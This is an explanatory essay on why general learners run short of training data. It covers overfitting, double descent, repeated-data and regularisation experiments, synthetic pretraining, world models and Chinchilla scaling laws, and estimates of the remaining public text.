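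A learner can have unlimited data of one kind and none of another. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers. They learned to copy the even numbers in the training set and some they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example. All even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no quantity of them would have shown the networks that the last digit can change. Larger networks made the same mistake. A person would have assumed that the rule was the same for odd numbers.

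Recording more about each example can also make the shortage worse. Suppose the estate agent has ten million past sales, with 20 yes/no facts about each flat. These facts have about a million possible combinations, so there are roughly ten sales for each. If the agent records ten more facts, the dataset grows by half, but the number of combinations rises to about a billion, or 100 for every sale. Collecting more examples cannot keep up with this growth. If a data-gathering machine doubles in length, width, height and running time, it can take in at most 16 times as much data, and four extra yes/no facts multiply the combinations by 16.

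The agent could ignore the extra facts, but knowing which ones to ignore is itself background knowledge. People currently supply much of that knowledge, a dependence that Roitblat (2025) calls "anthropogenic debt" in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He lists what people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the way the model represents words, and the choice of problems. He credits the machine only with adjusting parameters. Counting contributions this way understates the machine's share, because those adjustments produce nearly everything a model knows about the world. But choosing what to train on is a real contribution, and a fully general learner would have to do it alone.

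Some writers mean something different by too much data. In *A simplicity bubble problem and zemblanity in digitally intermediated societies*, Abrahão, Cavassane and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that "too much information tends to behave like very little information", because a larger dataset contains more patterns that arose by chance. The longest run of heads is typically about nine in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and about 19 in a million. A program that searches for long runs will find longer ones in the larger record, but they are still due to chance. The paper argues that some sufficiently large datasets will mislead any given learning program, and that no program can reduce the chance of this below a certain level. This could happen even if every situation were common, so the double bind does not depend on it.

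### Wang's definition of intelligence

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, treats the shortage as permanent. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time to run that procedure.

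According to Wang, an intelligent system must work under three conditions. It must be finite, with roughly fixed speed and memory. It must work in real time, meaning that new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must be open, with no limits on what its tasks can be about. A doctor working alone in an emergency department faces all three conditions.

Wang defines adaptation as drawing on past experience to predict what will happen and decide how to use limited resources. It still counts as adaptation if the future differs from the past and the attempt fails. Wang treats a fixed ability, however impressive, as the opposite of intelligence. A fixed ability usually works better in a static environment because it is simpler and more efficient, and nothing works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence has the advantage in environments that change, but not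 too fast.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, object to including limited resources in the definition. They argue that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system does not necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow.

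Under Wang's definition, an intelligent system is certain to meet situations it is unprepared for, because a system prepared for everything would not need intelligence. On this view, background knowledge helps with the double bind, but no amount of it is enough, since new experience can contradict any belief. Wang's program, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), therefore keeps a measure of the evidence for each belief, revises it with new experience, and divides its time among tasks by priority.

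Wang's definition has a drawback for anyone who wants to know what AI will be able to do, because a model with an enormous store of fixed skills could do most paid work without meeting it. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

### Which steps could fail

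Some of the five steps are claims about the world, and others are matters of logic or definition, so different findings would count against each kind.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A general learner meets many situations with few examples | Empirical, though Wang makes it part of the definition | Evidence that nearly all the tasks people care about belong to a limited number of kinds, each with plenty of data |
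| With few examples and weak priors, it overfits | Mathematical if the learner has no preference among the rules that fit, and empirical for real networks | Large networks that learn well from small datasets without any earlier training |
| Enough examples of everything would cost too much | Empirical, and the answer changes as prices fall | A cheap source of rare examples, such as simulation |
| Each cure makes the other trouble worse | Arithmetic, as long as the mix of data and the learning method stay the same | Evidence that examples of common situations improve performance on rare ones |
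| Only background knowledge offers a way out | Nearly true by definition | Nothing, if background knowledge includes what a model learns from other data |

The argument depends most on the doubtful claim that solving either problem makes the other worse. The arithmetic treats every situation as separate, so a learner can learn a rare fact only from the few mentions of it. This is true of an obscure person's date of birth, which no other fact reveals, but not of situations that share a structure. Świechowski himself gives the example of cooking, where learning to make one dish teaches a person a lot about making others. If what a model learns from examples carries over in this way, more data helps even with situations that the data does not contain. How far it carries over is an empirical question about what models learn in pretraining.

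The conclusion that only background knowledge helps is not very informative, because when a task has too few examples of its own, anything that compensates for the shortage counts as background knowledge. That includes what a model has learned from a trillion words about other subjects. The argument is therefore not a reason to stop collecting data and write knowledge in by hand.

Earlier statements of the same idea also leave this choice open. Lenat's *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989) argued that most learning happens at the fringe of what the learner already knows, so a learner who knows more learns faster. Lenat was then leading Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, but the principle applies equally to knowledge that a machine picks up from text. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an online essay, likewise argues that a learner can skip steps only by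 reusing knowledge from elsewhere. That knowledge could come from an engineer or a larger training set.

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, progress in the last few years has come mainly from more and better data, and it is unclear whether training has become much more sample-efficient. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that automating the economy would take millions of recorded examples of every job, which people would need years or decades to collect. It replies that AI systems doing AI research could first invent learning methods that need less data. Such methods would escape the arithmetic of the double bind, which assumes a fixed learning method. They would also fit the argument's conclusion, because a method that learns more from the same examples does so through a better inductive bias, which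 the learner brings to the task.

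## Overfitting and learning more from limited data

Experiments can test two steps of the double bind. The second step is that a learner with few examples and weak priors overfits. The fourth is that easing the shortage of examples increases the computation needed for training, and reducing that computation worsens the shortage. Large neural networks do not fit either claim neatly.

### A curve through ten points

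Suppose the estate agent has records of ten flats, with floor areas of 40, 50, 60 and so on up to 130 square metres. True prices rise in a straight line with area, but accidents such as a hurried seller shift each sale by about £10,000 up or down. A line has two parameters and misses most of the ten points. A polynomial with ten parameters, which adds up powers of the area as high as the ninth, can pass through all of them, and only one such curve does. It makes no errors on the records, but it is much worse than the line on other flats:

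| Floor area of a new flat | Typical error of the line | Typical error of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 85 m² | £3,200 | £8,800 |
| 45 m² | £5,400 | £61,000 |
| 140 m² | £6,800 | £4.3 million |

The curve has to bend to fit the random variation in the prices, and the bends grow towards the ends of the range. Its prediction for the 140 m² flat is a weighted sum of the ten recorded prices, and the price of the 90 m² flat has a weight of 252. If that flat happened to sell for £10,000 too much, the prediction rises by about £2.5 million. This is classical overfitting, and the classical advice is to use far fewer parameters than examples.

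### Double descent

The curve had ten parameters, one for each point, which is the worst possible number. With 1,000 parameters, infinitely many curves pass through the ten points, and the result depends on which one training produces. If the formula is a sum of terms, each multiplied by one parameter, training that starts with every parameter at zero produces the curve whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares.

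Statisticians can calculate the effect in a simple case. A formula multiplies each of p independent, normally distributed measurements by its own parameter and adds up the results, and a training program fits it to n noisy examples. On new cases, the noise in the examples causes an average squared error of

p / (n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1, and n / (p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1,

in units of the variance of the noise. With 100 examples, the formula gives:

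| Parameters | Error caused by noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Researchers call this kind of pattern double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls because it learns more of the true pattern, then rises because it starts to fit noise, and then falls again once it has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. In the example, noise adds no more error with 1,000 parameters than with 10. With 1,000, each bit of noise shifts many parameters slightly, and the effects of these shifts on a new case mostly cancel out.

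A training set of 100 examples cannot determine 1,000 parameters. If the true pattern depends equally on all 1,000 measurements, the trained formula captures only about a tenth of it. Extra parameters reduce the harm from noise, but they do not supply a suitable inductive bias, so a very large formula predicts well only if training tends to produce solutions that resemble the true pattern.

Double descent also occurs during training. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on mostly unique text, with a small part repeated many times. The models' error on new text could rise midway through training, and a predictable range of repeat counts did surprisingly severe damage. The worst damage was to the parts of the network that copy patterns from earlier in a text, which the researchers associate with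 generalisation. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues measured such damage when 10% of a model's training compute went to repeated documents. At the most harmful repeat count, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute.

Gwern (2024) takes the idea of spare parameters much further in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Gwern suggests that people generalise well because the brain has vastly more connections than its experience could determine, and that AI developers could copy this by briefly training models with trillions of parameters on small, varied datasets. Gwern considers the proposal unlikely to be right.

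### The preference for simple functions

Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, yet they generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether a built-in preference for simple functions explains this.

The researchers used functions that turn seven yes/no inputs into one yes/no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity, which they measured by how well a list of its 128 outputs compresses.

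To test whether this preference caused good generalisation, they weakened it in one type of network by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, which makes complicated functions more likely. They trained one network with the strong preference and one with the weak preference on 64 of the 128 input combinations until neither made any errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training cases perfectly, and a learner that chose among these at random was right half the time on the test cases. When the target was a simple function, the network with the strong preference did much better than the other, although they were the same size.

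In the weakened network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average one, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The stronger preference roughly cancels this growth. When the researchers allowed the strongly biased network to use more and more complex functions, its error hardly changed, whereas the error of a learner without a preference rose steadily.

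Size alone therefore does not cause overfitting. A learner overfits when it has few examples and no suitable preference among the answers that fit them, and a neural network's design already supplies one such preference. The second step of the double bind applies to learners with weak priors, but large networks do not obviously have weak priors.

This leaves much unexplained. Mingard and colleagues say researchers have no agreed explanation of why very large networks work so well, and their own test used a toy problem. It also doesn't explain why one network design generalises better than another, the question that matters most to developers. The preference doesn't help with every target either, since the strongly biased network did as poorly as the other one on very complex functions.

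### Repeating text

The simplest way to get more from limited data is to train on it several times. Charton and Kempe (2024) note in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples* that this used to be normal. The first GPT, from 2018, trained for about 100 epochs, or passes through its data, and GPT-2 for about 20, while recent models train on most of their text only once.

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to measure the effect of repeating training data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a loss (prediction error on unseen text) only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Further passes brought useful gains up to about the 16th, and very little after that.

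They described the decline with a formula. If a model makes R extra passes over U tokens, the result is equivalent to training once on

U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

fresh tokens, where R\* is a constant of about 16. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.7 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 17 times.

The formula allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. Some of the models did get worse, and the formula significantly underestimated their loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that a separate penalty for overfitting fits better. In its simplest form the penalty is

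P × R × N / U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant. Doubling the size of the model therefore doubles the penalty, and doubling the amount of different text halves it. The team tested a more detailed version by training the models that each formula recommended for 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The Chinchilla scaling law, the usual guide for dividing compute between parameters and text, treats every token as new and recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes. The new formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and this model predicted new text better.

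Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by how much fresh text would have brought the same improvement. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh text. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated text fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes, and with 300 tokens per parameter this took about ten. When every model had the same billion tokens, one with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion after about four. When the researchers increased the text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes on web text stayed close to four at every size.

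Training on each part of the text several times in a row gave far worse results than training on the whole collection from start to finish several times. Models overfit after fewer passes on computer code, which is more predictable than prose. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting, so other models may tolerate more repetition.

### Arithmetic that needed repetition

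In these experiments, repeated text is at best about as good as fresh text. Charton and Kempe found that it can be much better. They trained small transformers on arithmetic problems, for which a computer can generate as many different examples as it likes. One task was to multiply two whole numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after dividing by 67. Every model trained on 600 million examples, but the number of different ones varied:

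| Different examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% |
| 600 million | 1 | 3.0% |

A model that always answers zero gets about 3% accuracy. Models trained on ten million examples or fewer overfitted and learned nothing useful. Models given fresh examples throughout training never started to learn. Individual runs varied widely around the averages, and only 7 of the 25 models trained on 50 million examples mastered the task completely.

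The result was similar for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. After a billion examples, models that saw 25 million different pairs about 42 times each could recognise 62 of the divisors from 1 to 100, while models that saw only new pairs could recognise 27. Repeating even a small random part of the data helped. When the researchers used 50,000 of 100 million examples 3,000 times each, the number of divisors recognised rose from 37 to 69.

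Nobody has a full explanation. Possibly a model needs to see the same case repeatedly before it can find the method behind it, as a student may gain more from going over a few worked examples than from glancing at hundreds. The experiments used models with at most 35 million parameters and exact mathematical tasks, so they do not show that a large language model would learn more from less text. But they do show that more distinct data can make a model perform worse when the total amount of training stays the same, even when neither cost nor chance patterns are involved.

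### Discouraging memorisation

The usual defence against overfitting is regularisation, which means changing training to make a model less likely to memorise its examples. The most common form is weight decay, which pulls each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step, so a parameter can only stay large if many examples keep pushing it away from zero. This strengthens the preference for small parameters that makes the second descent possible.

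Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with a fixed 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as it could use. With the standard settings, it did overfit. Loss started to rise after too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team then tuned the weight decay for each size and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the standard amount. With this setting, the larger models were always better, and their loss followed a smooth curve:

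loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The best loss that a single model could reach by growing was therefore about 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models did better, and three models of 300 million parameters were enough to beat that limit.

The team estimated that combining large models, many passes over the data, strong weight decay and averaging could match what the standard method would achieve with 5.17 times as much text. This figure is extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models. More practically, the team trained one model with 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. The methods also helped when the team trained an existing model further on mathematical text, where they did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard method did with 73 billion.

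Other forms of regularisation add to these gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models to predict the next token both from ordinary text and from copies with some tokens randomly hidden. A model can't recite a memorised passage if part of it is missing, so it has to rely on more general patterns. Even with strong weight decay, the method improved results about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text, and it helped large models more than small ones.

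These results limit the second step of the double bind in another way. Language models overfit a small body of text if developers train them with the usual settings, but those settings date from when data was plentiful.

### Spending compute instead of data

A developer can also use compute to make new training material. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, start from the observation that ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, although many documents are about the same thing. Their method has three steps:

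1. A search program finds pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a research paper and a piece of code that implements it.
2. The language model learns to write the second document of a pair when it is given the first.
3. The model then writes billions of tokens of new documents from the originals, and a fresh model trains on the old and new text together.

For example, the model turned a forum user's request for good coffeehouses in San Diego into an essay about espresso machines and coffee beans.

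The researchers tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens of real text. They trained one version on this text 20 times. They trained another on the real text 12.5 times and on 75 billion tokens of synthetic text once. They trained a third on 200 billion different real tokens, to show what unlimited data would achieve. The three versions' average scores on six sets of questions were 47.7%, 50.0% and 53.2%, so the synthetic text produced 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much real data. In a larger test with 50 billion real tokens, it produced 48% of the gain, although the whole gain was only 1.7 percentage points.

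An automatic check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller test and 8.7% in the larger one, against 1.8% of real documents. The comparison also matched only the number of tokens that the final models read, and left out the compute used to find the pairs and write the new text. Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the "poor inductive bias" of transformers. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer that B is A, so it gains from text that states this explicitly. A learner with a better bias would infer it without the extra text.

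*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared restating text with repeating it in small models limited to ten million words of training text. An AI system designed and ran the experiments. The two methods led the models to use the surrounding text in different ways, and which worked better depended on what the model had to predict.

Language models can be trained on data other than text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on moving patterns in a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. The researchers generated a new random rule for every sequence and kept only sequences that were neither trivially repetitive nor easy to compress. To predict how a sequence continues,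 the model has to work out the rule from the part it has already seen.

After 164 million tokens of this, the models were trained on ordinary text. One with 3 billion parameters was trained on 98 billion tokens of it, so the grids made up less than 0.2% of its training. Its final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was about 6% lower than that of a model that had not seen the grids. It also reached that model's final perplexity with 1.6 times fewer tokens. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good web text, ten times as much, helped less. Gains on reasoning tests were mixed. On school mathematics problems, the share that a smaller model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

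The grids contain no facts about the world and no language, so the models gained a better prior. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that look up relevant earlier tokens. The models had probably become better at finding a pattern in what they had just read, which is useful for almost any text.

A third approach is to do more computation on each word. A standard transformer passes its input through a stack of different layers, so a deeper network has more parameters and overfits more easily. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) instead applied the same layer repeatedly, which adds computation but hardly any parameters. They worked with 10 million or 100 million words, the limits in the BabyLM competition, which are close to the number of words a child hears.

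As the standard models grew, they fitted the training text better, but at the smallest data budgets their scores on some tests stopped rising or fell. With 10 million words of training text, the best standard model had an average score of 45.07, and a recursive model that applied its layer 16 times scored slightly higher, at 46.16. Repeating the layer more than 16 times lowered the score slightly, perhaps because the network became harder to train. With 100 million words, a recursive model of 124 million parameters beat a standard model ten times its size on a test of grammar, but did worse on tests of concepts and of longer passages.

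### Practising inside a learned model

Programs that learn to act by trial and error can also learn a world model, which predicts the results of their actions. They can then practise in situations simulated by the model, so they need less experience of the real task.

EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, combines a world model with planning. Before each move, it picks a few possible actions, predicts how the game would continue after each, and spends most of its computation on the most promising ones. It also reanalyzes old games with its latest model, so it can learn something new from the same game several times. On a standard set of Atari games, it gets only 100,000 steps of play in each, or about two hours. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, its median was 1.29 and its average was 2.43, raised by a few very high scores.

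The program still does badly on some games where a player must explore for a long time and carry out many correct actions before scoring any points. A world model can help the program learn more from a reward, but only once the program has found one. A person who sees a key and a locked door has an idea of what to try first. The program does badly partly because it lacks this kind of background knowledge, which more imagined practice does not supply.

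Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes thousands of decisions in the right order, without playing the game itself. The program learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of contractors' recorded play, including their mouse and keyboard actions, and then practised inside the simulator. It did substantially better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. The simulator predicted the effects of actions nearly as well when it was given the recorded actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. This matters because the internet has a great deal of video, but very little of it includes a record of the actions taken.

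Figures such as "two hours" count only real play. The programs also process a much larger amount of imagined play, so they replace real experience with computation. This is worthwhile when real experience is hard to collect, as it is for a robot, and less so when the real environment is a computer program that takes little compute to run.

### Epiplexity

Classical information theory makes it puzzling that synthetic data can help at all. Text that a program computes from an existing corpus contains no information beyond the corpus, the program and any random numbers it used, so a learner with unlimited compute would gain nothing from it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, is puzzling for the same reason. Its large network reached superhuman skill by training from the rules alone, which are very short.

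Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve the puzzle by measuring what a learner with limited compute can extract from data. They consider all the programs that could predict the data within a given time limit, and choose the one with the smallest total of

length of the program + log₂(1 / the probability it gives to the data).

The second term is the number of bits needed to write down everything the program failed to predict, so the total is the length of a complete description of the data. The epiplexity of the data is the first term alone, the length of the best program. It measures structure, while the second term measures what looks random to this learner.

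A page that repeats the same line scores low on both terms. A photograph with shuffled pixels also has low epiplexity, because no program can find much structure in it, but its second term is very large. An ordinary photograph of an animal, or the code of a complicated algorithm, has high epiplexity.

How much there is to learn from data depends on how long the learner can compute. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but learners with a realistic amount of compute can't discover it from its output, so the output is noise to them. Limited compute can also give a learner more to learn from the same data. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules, shapes called gliders form and move in predictable ways. A learner with enough compute could apply the rules directly, but a weaker one does better to learn about gliders, which are not part of the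 rules. This may be why patterns generated by a tiny random rule can help to train a language model.

The researchers also propose a rough way to measure epiplexity. They train a network on the data and add up, over all the tokens, how far the loss was above its final level. If loss falls steadily from 6 to 4 bits per token over the first billion tokens and then stays flat, the sum is a billion bits. If loss never falls, the network has learned nothing and the sum is zero. They report that data with higher epiplexity tends to help models more with unfamiliar tasks, but note that the measure doesn't show whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

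The main consequence for the double bind is that the size of a dataset does not determine how much learners can get from it. They can learn more from the same corpus if someone reorders, rewrites or extends it by computation.

### Whether the cures undo each other

The fourth step of the double bind holds for a fixed training method. Chai and Xiong calculated the best use of compute for training on 500 million tokens of web text. Loss was lowest with 164 million parameters and about 5.3 passes over the text, and increasing either raised the loss within the range they tested. Under those conditions, a developer cannot make up for a shortage of text with more compute.

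Changing the method removes this limit. Lovelace and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, which requires no extra compute, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Training first on cellular automata reduces both the text and the compute that a model needs to reach a given level. In these two cases, easing the shortage of data doesn't increase the compute needed, so the fourth step is false as a general rule.

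Most of the other methods do use more compute to save data, and the extra compute is large relative to the saving. By the Chinchilla rule, 200 million tokens call for a model with about 10 million parameters and one pass through the data. The largest model that Kim and colleagues trained on this amount had 140 times as many parameters and made eight passes, which takes 1,120 times as much compute, and they also needed averaging to approach a fivefold saving in data. The run still used little compute because the dataset was so small. With the same proportions, compute grows with the square of the amount of text, so 10 trillion tokens would take 2.5 billion times as much. Developers with trillions of tokens can therefore use only mild versions of these methods, while those with a small specialised collection can use the strong ones.

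Nearly all the experiments with text also measure average performance on data much like the training data. The double bind is mainly about rare situations, and average performance could improve entirely because of common ones. In the experiments that do cover rare cases, the results depend on whether those cases share structure with other data. Dreamer 4 could reuse what it had learned about Minecraft in situations that no contractor had recorded. But synthetic documents had several times as many factual errors as real ones, and EfficientZero V2 failed at games where it rarely encountered rewards. Extra compute can help a model learn patterns that are only implicit in a dataset, but not facts that are missing from it.

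## The cost and supply of very large training sets

The third step of the double bind is that training on enough examples of every situation would take more compute than anyone can afford. Whether this is true depends on how fast models improve with more text and compute, how much text exists, and what a large training run costs.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Training a language model takes roughly

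6 × N × D

calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Earlier work had advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and to use only 1.8 times as much text. It had judged the effect of using less text from the middle of long runs, where a model does worse than it would at the end of a shorter run. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion.

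They summarised their results in a formula that researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built to test it:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text. The team chose A, B, α and β to fit the results.

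The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants implied that the best split was about 70 tokens per parameter, although the Chinchilla model itself had used 20. The new ones imply about 20:

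loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366.

This formula shows why the split matters. The three models below took similar amounts of compute to train. Gopher and Chinchilla are DeepMind's, and the third is the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the figures for Llama 3, which was trained on different text, so its penalties are only illustrative.

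| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited text | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Gopher was short of text, and Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests. The split is at its best when moving a little compute from parameters to text, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Adding 1% more parameters cuts the size penalty by α per cent, and adding 1% more text cuts the text penalty by β per cent. At the best split the two gains are equal, so

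α × size penalty = β × text penalty.

Because α and β are nearly the same, the two penalties are nearly the same as well.

To halve both penalties, a developer needs 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as much text, which takes 49 times as much compute. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) offers an explanation for these steeply diminishing returns. It models training data as many separate subtasks, a few common and most rare. In this model, a learner masters the common subtasks early, and each later one lowers the average loss by less because it comes up less often. These shrinking gains add up to a curve like the one in the formula. Brill tested the theory only on small artificial datasets. If it holds for text, a tiny improvement in average loss could reflect many newly learned rare skills, the kind that matters for the double bind.

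By this formula, a model with 34 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss as Llama 3 8B with less than a fifth of the training compute. But running a model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so Llama 3 8B needs only about a quarter as much compute to run as the larger model. By this reckoning, that saving makes up for its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as deliberately overtrained. Their developers train on more data to save compute later, so the size of today's training sets partly reflects how many people use the models.

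### How much text a larger model can save

A larger model can reach the same loss with less text, and the formula sets a limit on the saving. Take a model with the best split, and call its text penalty P. Its size penalty is then (β/α) × P, and its total penalty is (1 + β/α) × P. A model with unlimited parameters has no size penalty, so it can reach the same loss with a text penalty of (1 + β/α) × P. The text penalty is proportional to 1 / D^β, so the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

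(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The factor is about 8.5 with the original constants (α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849) and about 7.1 with the corrected ones (α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658). With the corrected constants, even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh of the text.

Most of this saving is out of reach in practice, because the compute needed rises sharply near the limit. With the corrected constants, the same loss takes:

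| Text used | Parameters needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.5 times as many | 1.3 times as much |
| One quarter | 17 times as many | 4.3 times as much |
| One sixth | 450 times as many | 75 times as much |
| One seventh | 240,000 times as many | 35,000 times as much |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a rounded limit of about ten in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argues that the gap between how much data models and people need is too wide for any increase in model size to close, in reply to people who think a model as large as a brain would learn from as little data as a person does.

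The calculation supports this for the method it describes, but the result depends on the starting point. Llama 3 8B is far from the best split between model size and training text, so under the formula a model of unlimited size could match it with about 170 times less text. The law also leaves out the text a developer can save with repeated passes, strong weight decay and averaging. It describes average loss, and a model could need much more or less text than the law predicts for any particular skill.

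### Scaling laws in 2025 and 2026

Later work has supported the general shape of the law but weakened confidence in its details. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes listed in the DeepMind paper differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula. When they refitted the law with each set of sizes, the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. It also held under most of the larger errors they deliberately introduced, but errors that affected small and large models differently could make it rise or fall with compute.

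The Chinchilla law assumes that parameters and text reduce the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two collections of training runs and found that increasing both together helps more than the law predicts. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

loss = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k.

On these two collections the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new law's predictions for runs outside the fitted range were usually 1.5 to 3 times more accurate. On a set of runs with computer code and on DeepMind's original results, k was between about 0.77 and 0.90, close to the Chinchilla law's value of 1, and the new law was only about as accurate as the old one. The infinite-parameter calculation still works for any k, because two models have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal. For the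 two main collections, the new constants give a saving of between 2.6 and 8.6 times, compared with between 4.3 and 14 times for the original Chinchilla form fitted to the same runs. The most that a larger model can save has changed but is still small. The best number of tokens per parameter is less settled, because it fell as compute grew in one collection and rose in the other.

Forecasts of much larger runs are less reliable still. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published collections of runs and looked for curves that fitted the results at least as well as the one found by the standard method. They then extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. For the same target loss, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic. Some of this gap arose because the standard method failed to find the best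 fit. But on artificial data, where they could guarantee that two curves were within 1% of the best fit, the two still differed by a factor of 75. Any claim that reaching some level of skill by scaling is affordable, or that it is not, therefore depends on a choice among curves that fit the evidence about equally well.

### How much text is left

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the rest several times. The underlying paper (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since revised) projects that training sets will reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models.

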